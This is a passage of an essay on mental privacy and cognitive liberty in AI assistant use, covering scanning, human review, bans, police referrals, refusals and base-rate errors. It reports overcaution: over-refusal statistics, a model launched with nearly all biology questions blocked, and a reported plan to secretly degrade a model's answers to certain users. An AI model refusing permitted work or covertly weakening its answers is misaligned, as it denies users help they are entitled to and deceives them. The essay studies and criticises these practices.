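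Some of the reasons for protecting a diarist's brain also apply to the page he writes on. Reading the page could humiliate him as much as reading his brain would, and the prospect could make him afraid to think freely. But a brain scanner, unlike a reviewer who reads his typing, could also reveal thoughts he had decided to keep to himself. Weak parity thus supports serious protection for the page, though probably somewhat less than for a brain.

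### If brains became readable

*Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos’ “Data, Metadata, Mental Data?”* (2023), a commentary in an American bioethics journal, uses the idea of parity between phones and brains to argue against absolute protection. Brains are private today because nobody has the technology to read them in detail, which does not tell us what people would allow if the technology improved. The commentary suggests that if the government could read minds, many people would let it obtain evidence of child abuse from a suspect's mind by legal means. Treating a phone like a brain would then mean allowing warrants for both.

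The commentary concedes that this prediction is contentious, but it offers a more concrete example against the sweeping claim that all data that have ever been part of an extended mind deserve absolute protection. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in itself. Suppose a man keeps such images on a phone that he uses so constantly and fluently that it meets every condition for being part of his mind. If mental data were absolutely protected, no warrant could cover the images.

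A defender can answer that the man can copy and sell the image files, which harms the child again, but cannot do this with his memories. So the law could exclude illegal images from the protection without exposing diaries. This is a fair answer, but it gives up strong parity, because it accepts that an external part of the mind may deserve less protection because of what people can do with it. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, to a conversation in which an assistant helps someone plan a break-in.

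The law already makes some people disclose what is in their heads. *The Right to Mental Privacy* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) points out that the European Court of Human Rights considered a witness's duty to reveal memories of a crime under freedom of expression, which is a qualified right. Someone who saw a stabbing may have to describe it in court. The law generally lets defendants stay silent, and a witness keeps some control over the answer, which a brain scan might remove. Still, if the page deserves exactly the protection that the brain has now, its protection would also have exceptions.

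Palermos's best reply to the commentary is in his Cardiff University post, which does not mention it. He observes that people have always lived with near-absolute mental privacy, and suggests it may be a part of human psychology "that we could [not] easily do without". On this view, it doesn't matter that the privacy began as an accident of biology. People never chose to need sleep either, but a technology that abolished sleep might do them great harm.

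The reply is a good reason for caution about reading brains. It is less persuasive about monitoring assistants, because a diarist whose conversations can be searched under a warrant can still think in silence. How much he loses depends on how much of his thinking he does by typing, and for some people that share is growing. Palermos himself calls the decision about absolute protection nuanced.

His position has some historical support. According to Holland (2018), the US Constitution gave personal papers near-absolute protection for almost two centuries, even against an otherwise valid warrant. So a legal system can exempt private writing from searches and still prosecute criminals. But American courts later abandoned the rule, and an AI assistant, unlike a diary, can answer questions and draft threats.

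### Whether protecting one mind restricts all the others

The medical ethicist Parker Crutchfield makes a different argument against strong cognitive liberty in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*. The paper begins with a neighbour who cooks strong-smelling food with the windows open, so that tiny particles drift into the house next door. If property rights forbade every such intrusion, the neighbour could not cook, and a rule meant to let people use their property would stop them from using it. Philosophers call this the hog-tying problem.

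Crutchfield argues that a right over one's mind has the same problem. People constantly change one another's thoughts without permission. The wording of a choice affects what people choose, finding dropped money can make them more helpful, and a loud noise can make them less so. A right against all uninvited influence would forbid almost everyone from speaking or making loud noises. But if cognitive liberty permits these ordinary influences, Crutchfield thinks it must also permit many of the drugs and devices that its defenders want to forbid, because he can find no principled line between them.

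He tries about a dozen rules. A rule against influences that bypass reason would forbid the ordinary effects of wording, while a rule against trickery would permit the open use of force to reform a prisoner's mind. Libertarians facing the same problem with property sometimes allow any intrusion for which the victim can be adequately compensated. Applied to minds, that rule would let a company read people's thoughts for profit if it paid them enough.

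A right over one's mind doesn't require a precise threshold between trivial and significant influences. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, compares an ordinary perfume, which may slightly affect the feelings of people nearby, with a chemist's perfume that makes everyone fall in love with the wearer. He admits that nobody has found a clear threshold. But lawmakers could ban the second perfume without one, just as they limit noise at night without determining the exact volume at which it becomes wrong.

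The argument does not apply to covert scanning. Crutchfield says it leaves intact any right against surveillance, because watching minds, unlike influencing them, is not a normal part of human life. This seems correct. The diarist's colleagues cannot avoid affecting his mood, but they can easily avoid reading his diary, and a provider could stop scanning it without preventing anyone else from thinking.

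People also read minds when they guess from a man's face that he is angry, and a right against all such guesses would make ordinary life impossible. Crutchfield's argument could be extended to reject that right, but not a narrower right against opening his private writing, which would leave ordinary life possible. The argument has more force against a user who knows about the scanning and complains that it changes what he writes, because he is complaining about influence.

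He also leaves people free to use available mind-changing technology, as long as they do not harm others. In the case of assistants, that freedom gives the diarist a reason to object to a ban, but enforcing the condition requires someone to be able to find out which users are planning harm.

### Tampering with a mind and taking part of it away

The right to mental integrity covers different acts from a right against reading. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Vera Tesink and colleagues consider what it would cover if the extended mind thesis were true, without arguing that it is. Tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after he said he wanted to go there could then infringe his mental integrity in the same way as altering Inga's brain would. Tampering with a smartphone could too.

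They also discuss a woman with epilepsy, known as Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of seizures. After she had worn it for several years, the manufacturer ran into financial difficulties and made her have it removed, and she suffered lasting distress. If the implant had become part of her mind, its removal plausibly infringed her mental integrity even apart from the distress.

By the same reasoning, a provider that bans the diarist and cuts him off from a year of conversations removes part of his mind. The harm is much smaller, since he needs no operation and can open an account with another company. But the comparison shows why a permanent ban could be more serious for a heavy user than a scan he never notices.

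Prison also separates people from the devices they think with, so Tesink and colleagues conclude that it could infringe mental integrity as brain interventions do. If courts may imprison some offenders, as most people accept, the extended right to mental integrity has to be qualified, because otherwise it would rule out prison as well as bans.

Cassinadri avoids some of these results with a layered right, which gives the biological mind stronger protection than the device when the device manipulates its user. He also counts an interference as a violation only if it happens without consent, bypasses the person's reasoning and causes mental harm. A silent scan changes nothing in the diarist's mind, so under this definition the diarist has to base his complaint on mental privacy.

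### Choosing between absolute and qualified protection

Even strong defenders of cognitive liberty usually accept some limits on it. According to Crutchfield, Farahany allows limits on cognitive liberty in general but treats freedom of thought as absolute. Courts would then need a way to decide which intrusions infringe freedom of thought.

Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, suggest three factors: the intrusion's mental effects and the method of producing them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen later adapted this approach to mental privacy. They consider how much control the method leaves the person, how important it is to the person to keep that particular content secret, the context of the intrusion, and the person's vulnerability.

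Ligthart and colleagues borrow the method from Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which absolutely forbids torture and inhuman treatment but applies only above a minimum level of severity. The European Court also considers the purpose of the treatment when it judges severity. Ligthart and colleagues deliberately leave purpose out, because a court that weighed the intruder's reasons would be testing whether the intrusion was proportionate, and the right would no longer be absolute.

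They write about using brain scans to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes. They would not give the diarist's page absolute protection, since they read Article 18 as covering only unexpressed thoughts. Their factors are still useful for comparing what providers do, if we assume for the moment that typing to an assistant does not count as expression.

The control factor counts against absolute protection for all typed conversations. In their view, the clearest violation is taking a person's thoughts without any expression or conscious control on that person's part, such as by hacking a brain implant, whereas the diarist chose every word. The content factor is harder to apply. They think secrecy matters much more for political or religious views than for a memory of a sunset, and they call an opinion about a colleague an unclear case. The diarist's page is that kind of case, although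 its violence makes it more sensitive than most complaints about colleagues.

The other two factors vary with what the provider does.

| Act | What it can cost the user | Who is especially vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Usually nothing he notices, but possibly a flag | People who write about violence or distress for harmless reasons |
| Human review | A stranger learns something intimate | People who confide most |
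| Ban | Loss of the tool and perhaps of past conversations | People who rely on it heavily |
| Referral | A police visit, arrest or loss of liberty | Teenagers and people in a mental-health crisis |

The case for absolute protection is weakest against **automated scanning**, but scanning still interferes with privacy. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose reports Ligthart and colleagues cite, holds that merely collecting personal data affects the right to privacy, as does examining it with an algorithm. A scan may affect each user only slightly but still matter a good deal overall because it covers everyone. Human-rights law has allowed even secret surveillance to prevent crime, so a qualified right would not rule out scanning as such. A provider could defend a scan for serious threats much more easily if it did not also use the results to sell advertisements.

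**Human review** exposes the diarist more, since a person can understand the page, remember it and perhaps recognise him. But it affects far fewer people if it happens only after a flag. A rule requiring a good reason for each review would suit it better than a complete ban.

A **ban** raises the question of punishment. Banning the diarist only because he had a violent fantasy comes close to penalising a thought, and the provider's reviewers should quickly see that he has asked for no help. Banning someone who tried to get an assistant to locate a victim is a response to conduct. The provider's statistics may not distinguish between the two bans.

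These factors most strongly support an absolute right against referral to the police, because the person referred may lose his liberty. But they deliberately leave out the purpose of an act, and referral is also the act most likely to save the manager's life. If the right were absolute, a provider could never report the man who wrote that he would wait in the car park with a knife. This is a strong reason to keep typed messages under a qualified right, with a high threshold for calling the police, so that the provider can take the danger to someone else into account.

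Some scholars would soften the absolute right. Ligthart (2025), in *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought*, denies that existing law makes it completely absolute and proposes a few implied limits that would leave its essence intact. Rollnert-Liern (2026) would still call the right absolute, but only as a rebuttable presumption. Under that presumption, a provider would have to explain why it had to refer a particular conversation to the police. That burden is sensible, but it makes the right qualified in practice.

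### Whether the right binds a company

Human-rights treaties bind the states that join them, not companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the diarist cannot simply accuse a provider of breaching the Covenant. But Ligthart and colleagues note that the right to privacy also requires states to pass laws and take other measures to give it effect. They quote a UN description of the private sphere as free from state intervention and from "excessive unsolicited intervention by other uninvited individuals". The diarist would therefore complain that his government had failed to restrain the provider. The government would have some room to decide how to restrain the provider, and it would also have to consider the manager's safety.

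A moral right over one's mind would bind companies directly. If reading a user's conversations with an AI assistant is like reading their brain, it makes little difference to them whether the reader works for a company or the state. There is still a case for stricter limits on the state, because it can imprison people and leaving a country is harder than switching providers. But a provider already holds the conversations, and its reviewers do not need a judge's permission to open them.

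Robert Goodin, a philosopher whose work Ligthart and colleagues apply to mental privacy, argues that the more a person or private company can affect someone's vital interests, the greater their responsibility to protect that person. On this view, a provider owes its users a good deal of protection, since it can read, keep and pass on what they confide. But Goodin's reasoning also supports protecting the manager, who may depend entirely on the provider for a warning.

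State monitoring is harder to separate from company monitoring when governments and companies work together. If a government orders providers to scan conversations, or threatens to punish those that do not, it is partly responsible for the scanning, and the limits on state searches ought to apply. Those limits would not stop a provider from volunteering a conversation to the state. A law could hold the state to the same threshold for accepting a volunteered conversation as for requesting one in an emergency.

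### Whether accepting the terms waives the right

Providers can answer much of this by saying that users agreed to the monitoring. Consent matters on most accounts of these rights. Under Andrea Lavazza's definition of mental integrity, which Cassinadri discusses, others may not read or alter a person's mental states without consent. Even the absolute freedom not to reveal one's thoughts protects against compulsion, so the diarist may still choose to show his page to a friend.

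Clicking "accept" is much weaker consent than handing a diary to a friend. The diary's owner chooses the friend and knows what the friend will read. A user opening an account can't know what he will write a year later or who will see it, and Christakis found that most of the leading assistants' interfaces did not warn that people might read conversations. Crutchfield, who is skeptical of strong mental privacy, suggests that a technology company manipulates people if it tricks them into sharing sensitive data. A product that encourages users to confide in it, but mentions human reviewers several pages into its privacy policy, comes uncomfortably close to doing that.

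Better consent would not fully settle whether monitoring is permissible either. Cassinadri cites an argument by Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an interference with someone's mind permissible. For example, a patient may freely agree to brain stimulation and end up alienated from their own mental states. Likewise, a clause that let any employee read any conversation out of curiosity would be unfair even if a user accepted it.

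A justified referral also does not depend on the user's agreement. If the man with the knife began every message by forbidding the provider to report him, the provider would still have good reason to call the police. Consent matters much more for uses that protect nobody, such as training and advertising, because the provider has little else to justify them.

Telling users about misuse monitoring is valuable mainly because it lets them decide what to type. A short notice in the chat window could explain that software looks for threats and that staff may read flagged conversations and may call the police. The notice would put off some dangerous users as well as harmless ones, but the diarist could choose to write private thoughts in a paper notebook instead.

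## Whether refusing a request interferes with the user's thinking

Suppose the diarist, halfway through his bad evening, asks the assistant to continue the scene in which his manager bleeds, and it refuses. The refusal reveals nothing to a stranger, so any complaint about it must be based on the second half of cognitive liberty, the freedom to use tools for thinking.

### How a refusal could narrow thinking

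People need tools to think some thoughts. Few can follow a long proof without writing it down, and a beginner in chemistry may need a clumsy question answered before knowing which question to ask. The argument is that if adults are free to think with tools, an assistant that refuses to discuss a subject narrows what they can think. The legal scholar Marc Blitz calls this freedom to think with tools "a right to think with technology", and McCarthy-Jones (2023) takes up the phrase in *Does AI have a right to free speech?*

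The communications consultant Caroline De Cock applies the idea to chatbots in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*. She compares a private exchange with a chatbot to jotting down thoughts in a notebook, and worries that refusals shape which ideas users come to see as thinkable. She relies on an article by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama about major chatbots that readily produced material for one side of questions such as transgender rights and European colonialism, but refused to do so for the other. De Cock accepts that providers may need stricter rules for content that people broadcast, but she wants them to allow free exploration in private exchanges.

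Her distinction between private and public use works well for opinions but badly for instructions. A one-sided essay has little effect on other people until someone publishes it, while directions for making a toxin can do harm after a single person has read them in private. So her argument is strongest against refusals to discuss contested views. Such refusals are worse when they are lopsided, because a student who gets a fluent case for one side may not notice that the other is missing.

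Saying that a refusal "narrows what one can think" usually overstates its effect. The diarist can still imagine the rest of the scene and write it himself. How much he loses depends on how far the reply would have helped him think. If he only wanted to know which knife stays sharp longest, he loses almost nothing, but a researcher who cannot solve a problem alone could lose a good deal.

### The burden of justification

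Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that even if an assistant is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, systematically disrupting it "demands justification proportionate to what it severs". This version of the complaint does not need the extended mind thesis.

They are writing about emotional and relational use, not misuse. They criticize warnings against treating an assistant as a companion, reminders to take a break, and systems that send emotionally sensitive messages to a different model. They also discuss OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which they say affected an estimated 800,000 users. In their view, institutions presume that people who value long conversations with an assistant are confused, and then treat their objections as further evidence of confusion. They think this especially harms neurodivergent users, some of whom find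 it easier to think when they don't have to read faces or manage how they come across.

Much of this carries over to misuse refusals. A provider that blocks an entire science should have to give a better reason than one that declines a single question. Bye and Kuhlmann also insist that anyone choosing a cautious default should count the harm from both kinds of error. A provider can easily count only the harm from bad answers, which may lead to lawsuits, because users usually do nothing about a needless refusal. Their practical proposals would work here too. They want providers to keep a public register of changes to how assistants behave, and to let users contest restrictions on their own use through a process that requires the provider to give its reasons instead of repeating its policy.

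Other parts of Bye and Kuhlmann's argument do not carry over to misuse. In most of the cases they discuss, the person at risk is the user, so the user's own account of what the conversation does for them is valuable evidence. In cases of misuse somebody else is at risk, and a user who means harm will give the same assurances as one who doesn't. Bye and Kuhlmann also direct their main objection at interventions aimed at how people understand their own experience, which they distinguish from limits on how a product behaves. Declining to explain how to make a nerve agent is a limit on the assistant's behavior, whereas telling the diarist that his page showed he was a dangerous man would come closer to the kind of intervention they object to.

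The word "severs" also fits some restrictions much better than others. A permanent ban severs a great deal, and so does withdrawing a model that someone has used daily for a year, but a single refusal leaves the rest of the conversation intact. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that intervention can be justified and endorse safeguards against clearly evidenced harms. This gives a standard for judging misuse refusals, and many would meet it.

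### Declining to help and preventing someone from thinking

The most natural defence of refusals is that declining to help someone is different from stopping them. If a librarian refuses a man's request to find out where his former wife now lives, the man is still free to think about her.

The defence is weaker if the librarian refuses to fetch a history of colonialism because she dislikes its argument. Although she has again only declined to help, the library exists to serve its readers' curiosity, and she controls the shelves. Refusing people help can wrong them if you have taken on the job of helping them and they have nowhere else to go. An AI provider is a private company without a public library's duties, but it advertises general help with thinking and encourages people to rely on it, so users can fairly complain about refusals that protect nobody. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for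 Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, mentions a case in which the chatbot Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of President Trump and of Elon Musk, whose company makes it.

A pharmacist who refuses to sell morphine without a prescription prevents the customer from getting it, because the law also stops other shops from selling it. Most people still think she is right to refuse, so the distinction between declining to supply something and preventing someone from getting it cannot settle the matter by itself. Her refusal is acceptable because morphine can kill and because patients who need it have a way to get it. If she also turned away one in five people who asked for cough syrup because a few customers misuse it, they would be right to complain.

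De Cock's notebook is the least apt of these comparisons. Its paper makes the word "blood" vanish as soon as the owner writes it, which is clearly interference because it destroys the owner's words. An assistant that refuses a request leaves the user's text intact and only declines to add to it. The comparison would be fairer if the provider deleted the user's text or closed the conversation so that he could not continue it, as OpenAI's new power to end chats may do.

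It also fits hidden tampering. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a plan that Anthropic announced in June for people who use its model Claude Fable 5 to develop competing AI models, which its terms forbid. Anthropic would make the model's help less effective in ways the user would not see, for instance by modifying the prompt, rather than refuse the requests or pass them to a different model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

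Secretly weakening answers to people who are building rival AI models would affect few diarists, but the method matters more than the number of people it reaches. Someone who is openly refused knows that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may think it is the best available and reason from it. Shaheed would use concealment as one of the factors for identifying manipulation, and by that test a secretly weakened answer interferes with thinking far more than a refusal does.

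The wording of a refusal can matter for the same reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o gave no reason, and found that 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to explain them. An explanation helps honest users rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but it can also help dishonest users rephrase theirs. Providers therefore have some reason to keep explanations brief on the most dangerous subjects.

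### The provider's choice of what its product says

A provider can also reply that an assistant's answers are the provider's own product and that it may decide what they contain. A publisher who rejects a manuscript has not censored the author. It would be strange if a user's freedom of thought obliged a company to write racist jokes on request.

American law gives companies considerable freedom of this kind. McCarthy-Jones reports that the US Supreme Court protects companies' political speech because citizens need to hear from "diverse and antagonistic sources" to think for themselves. On this reasoning, the company's freedom exists largely for the benefit of its audience. This is a good argument against a government that wants to dictate an assistant's answers, but a weaker one against a user who complains that the company has withheld something.

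McCarthy-Jones also worries that making companies liable for what their AI produces will lead them to restrict it more than necessary. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits create that pressure, since some of the claims concern what ChatGPT told the shooter. If a provider adopts a refusal because it fears being sued, the refusal is only partly its own editorial choice.

Radsch uses cognitive liberty to argue for more limits on AI. She wants laws that prohibit manipulation and require AI agents to act in their users' best interests. That duty would count against refusals that serve only the company, such as Grok's. It need not count against refusals that protect a victim, just as a lawyer's duty of loyalty to a client does not extend to helping the client plan a murder.

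### Whether users can go elsewhere

A user whose request is refused can usually consult a book, try another provider or run a freely available model at home. This makes a refusal much milder than a state ban on a drug. It also partly answers De Cock's complaint, since a student who wants the other side of an argument about colonialism can find it in any good library.

But a provider that defends a refusal by saying the user can find the information elsewhere weakens its own reason for refusing. If the information is easy to find, the refusal barely affects an honest user, but it also does little to stop a dishonest one. A refusal may prevent serious harm when nobody else can supply the information, but then an honest user who needs the same help has no alternative. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they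 could not find anywhere else". If so, a scientist working on a vaccine can't find them anywhere else either. The provider therefore has to defend the refusals that matter most by the size of the danger, because it cannot point to alternatives.

Users' alternatives can also shrink. Radsch argues that a few large companies are building AI so deeply into phones, operating systems and office software that opting out is becoming practically impossible. If every leading provider refused the same questions, telling users to try another company would not help them.

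### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) denies users help without making anyone safer, so how often it happens matters in judging whether refusals are proportionate. Researchers measure it with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two standard tests: a hand-filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts covering ten sensitive categories, and 214 safe prompts from XSTest, which is known for questions like how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Another AI model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses that are refusals of either kind.

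*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that recent models make few errors on the older tests of this kind. It reports a much higher refusal rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. The test consists of the prompts most likely to confuse the model, so this total does not show how often Opus 5 refuses ordinary harmless requests.

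The classifier issued almost three quarters of those refusals before the model had written one. A provider could therefore train its model to refuse less often and see little change in the total. The classifier's blocks also involved monitoring, since it had to scan each prompt.

The way researchers count refusals can change the result considerably. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* screened models on 7,664 prompts, of which 5,914 were harmless, 601 harmful and 1,149 controversial. Software that looks for stock opening phrases put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, but judging its responses by what they did gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 7.0% with the software to 11.5% with judging, because it refuses in a more conversational way. A comparison based on opening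 phrases could therefore rank two models unfairly. These figures include harmful prompts that a model ought to refuse, so they are not over-refusal rates.

Claude Fable 5 is an example from outside the laboratory. Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, the question went to Opus 5, which knows less biology and so is less useful to someone planning misuse. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The excessive blocking became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

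In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted outside experts, and retrained it. The company reports that this cut biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. That is a large improvement, but nobody can work out how many harmless questions are still blocked without knowing the number of switches before the change. Some certainly are, because Anthropic keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests it considers very likely harmless.

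Whether this was proportionate depends on who was asking. A patient who wanted help reading a blood test still got an answer, from a weaker model, so the loss was probably small. A virologist lost more, and still does, because Fable continues to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The danger is also greatest in those fields. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. If good and bad uses involve the same laboratory work, no classifier can separate them by subject alone.

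### Vetting users instead of refusing everyone

An obvious remedy is to check who the user is. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Mythos may therefore fully answer a verified researcher's question about a virus when Fable would refuse the same question from another user.

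Vetting has the same advantage as the pharmacist's prescription. A provider that can't identify honest specialists has to either refuse them all or help some dangerous people. Vetting lets it help the specialists. People who never apply seem no worse off than if the provider refused everyone, which suggests that vetting restricts thought less than refusing everyone does.

Applying for access, however, requires a user to disclose her name, employer and research plan, which a refusal does not. She has to explain what she is working on before she can explore it with the best tool, and an idea is hardest to explain when it is new. Someone who values mental privacy above the freedom to use tools could reasonably prefer an outright refusal.

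Vetting also favours people who have institutions behind them. Anthropic's programmes for Mythos 5.2 are for organisations. A plan for academic laboratories in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* is open only to principal investigators or their equivalents at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can then add members of their labs. This is a sensible way to check credentials, but a retired virologist or a gifted student without a supervisor would struggle to pass such a check, and a novelist who needs a plausible poisoning has no programme to apply to. If providers treat vetted access as the answer for serious users, they may feel less pressure to reduce wrongful refusals for everybody else, which would leave the people who never applied worse off.

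Vetting is more troubling when governments are involved. Anthropic says that it is working with the US government to establish access to Mythos-class models for life scientists. There are good reasons to consult a government about biological weapons. But while a company is exercising its own freedom when it chooses its customers, a state that helps choose who may use a powerful tool for thinking is closer to issuing licences, and the stricter limits on state power should then apply. For somebody with a passing question, refusal is still a milder restriction than vetting. For a specialist whose work depends on the answer, a fair and prompt application process restricts thinking much less than refusal does, provided that applicants have to supply only necessary information and can appeal.

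### What right-to-compute laws guarantee

Some American legislators have tried to protect the use of computers directly. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, the government may restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act covers software and machine learning as well as hardware. Its examples of compelling interests include dealing with fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from harmful deepfakes.

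Montana's Act protects against the kind of interference that worried Sententia and Boire. The state would have to meet a demanding test to ban residents from running an AI model at home. A state law ordering assistants to refuse a whole subject might have to meet the same test, but courts would first have to decide whether it restricts the use of computational resources. The Act bases its protection on property and free expression and does not mention freedom of thought, so a user would not have to show that typing to an assistant is thinking.

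The Act restrains government, so the diarist cannot use it against a company that declines to continue his revenge scene. It does not entitle a biologist in Montana to access to Mythos or require Anthropic to explain a refusal. It also does not bind the federal government, which can restrict AI models under its own laws. The Act protects only lawful purposes, so a man who asks for help breaking into his manager's house could not rely on it. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it.

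The Act might also help providers defend their refusals. A company that runs an assistant is itself using computational resources for a lawful purpose. If Montana passed a law requiring assistants to answer every lawful question, the company could argue that the law restricted how it uses its own machines.

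## How accurate monitoring is and how it changes what users ask

Mistakenly referring a user to the police can lead to officers visiting their home, which is more serious than mistakenly refusing to answer a question. If typed conversations have only qualified protection, a provider has to show that the benefits of reading and reporting them justify the intrusion. Whether they do depends heavily on how often the provider identifies the right people and whether other users become more guarded once they know they are being monitored.

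### Why most alarms could be false

When very few users are planning an attack, most referrals to the police can be wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assistant has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which makes 90 planners and about 1,000,000 other people. Reviewers read the flagged conversations and refer 80% of those planners and 1% of the others to the police. The police hear about 72 planners and about 10,000 people who were planning nothing, so about one referral in 140 is correct.

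The general formula is:

share of referrals that are right = (p × s × r) ÷ (p × s × r + (1 − p) × f × g)

The share of users planning an attack, p, is assumed to be one in 10 million. The classifier flags a share s of the planners and a share f of everyone else. Reviewers refer a share r of the flagged planners and a share g of the other flagged users. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

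| Change to the example | Planners referred | Others referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Nobody misses a single planner | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01%, not 0.1% | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Reviewers wrongly refer 0.1%, not 1% | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Both of those improvements | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 planners, not 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 6.7% |

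Catching every planner would hardly improve the result, because it would add only 28 correct referrals, compared with 10,000 mistaken ones. The share of referrals that are correct depends as much on the number of planners as on the false alarm rate, but nobody knows that number and a provider can do little to change it. To make its referrals more accurate, a provider has to report a smaller share of harmless users. For half the referrals in the example to be correct, it could report only about one harmless user in 14 million.

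The example counts each user once, but a real classifier may score every message. If each harmless message had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, someone who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, and false alarms would probably be concentrated among people who often write about violence for harmless reasons, such as crime novelists and the diarist.

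A monitoring system can be justified even if most of its referrals are wrong. In the example, the police receive reports on 139 harmless people for every person planning an attack. If each harmless person got a polite visit, many people would think the chance to stop 72 attacks justified the visits. The visits are harder to justify if officers arrive with guns drawn, or if they stop taking the reports seriously after a hundred wasted visits.

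Companies sometimes publish a single accuracy figure, which is nearly useless for something so rare. In the example, a system that flagged nobody would be 99.99999% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 100 people in a billion. TikTok (2025) reports that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If that means 0.8% of the removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly took down about 220,000 items in six months. Those mistakes are much easier to correct than a mistaken arrest, because TikTok can restore a video.

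### The numbers that providers publish

OpenAI refers far fewer people than the imaginary provider does. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and claims more than a billion users. Even if every referral was a mistake, it wrongly reported only about one user in five million over the three months. This is evidence against critics who use base rates to predict thousands of false accusations. But the total could also be low because OpenAI misses people who are dangerous.

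OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that OpenAI does not say how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned a specific person, or which countries' police received them. The most useful number would be how many of the people it reported turned out to be planning violence. OpenAI may not know this, since the police do not have to tell a company what they found. Its first safety report is supposed to contain "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but OpenAI has not committed to particular metrics.

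It would also help to know how many people's conversations reviewers read. In the example, reviewers read about 100 users' conversations for every person they refer. Someone who objects mainly to strangers reading private conversations should therefore care more about the number of reviews than the number of referrals.

Anthropic publishes more about bans. Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2025) give figures for the first halves of the two years, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

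| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. This suggests that the company now bans more people by mistake, although its staff may also have become more willing to reverse bans. There were probably more mistakes than the 42,000 reversals, because some people with a good case never appeal. But that total covers bans for everything from making dangerous requests to using Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, so it doesn't show how well the company recognises threats of violence.

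Child abuse material makes up most of what these companies report to outsiders. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, about 84% of them because a file matched a known image. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months. At that rate, OpenAI reports suspected child abuse roughly 300 times as often as it refers users to the police for other reasons.

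Governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' conversations 146 times in those six months. OpenAI made more referrals to the police than that in the following three months, so it now seems to contact them about users' conversations more often than governments ask for the content. The usual transparency reports don't count such referrals. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025, for example, lists two requests for content and no emergency requests, but omits cases that Anthropic reports on its own initiative.

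None of these figures is an error rate for the classifiers that look for threats. Most of the error rates that researchers have measured are for wrongly refused requests. OpenAI has published scores for a related system, which writes short summaries of safety-related context from a user's conversations to help ChatGPT respond safely. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more to the diarist, because a false note that he had threatened his manager would still be highly relevant. An average of 4.34 could result from many trivial errors or a few serious ones.

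### How well people review the flags

Providers rely on human reviewers to clear people whom the software has misjudged. In the example, the reviewers would have a million users to check, which would take about 46 people a year at five minutes per user. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman who did the work felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living".

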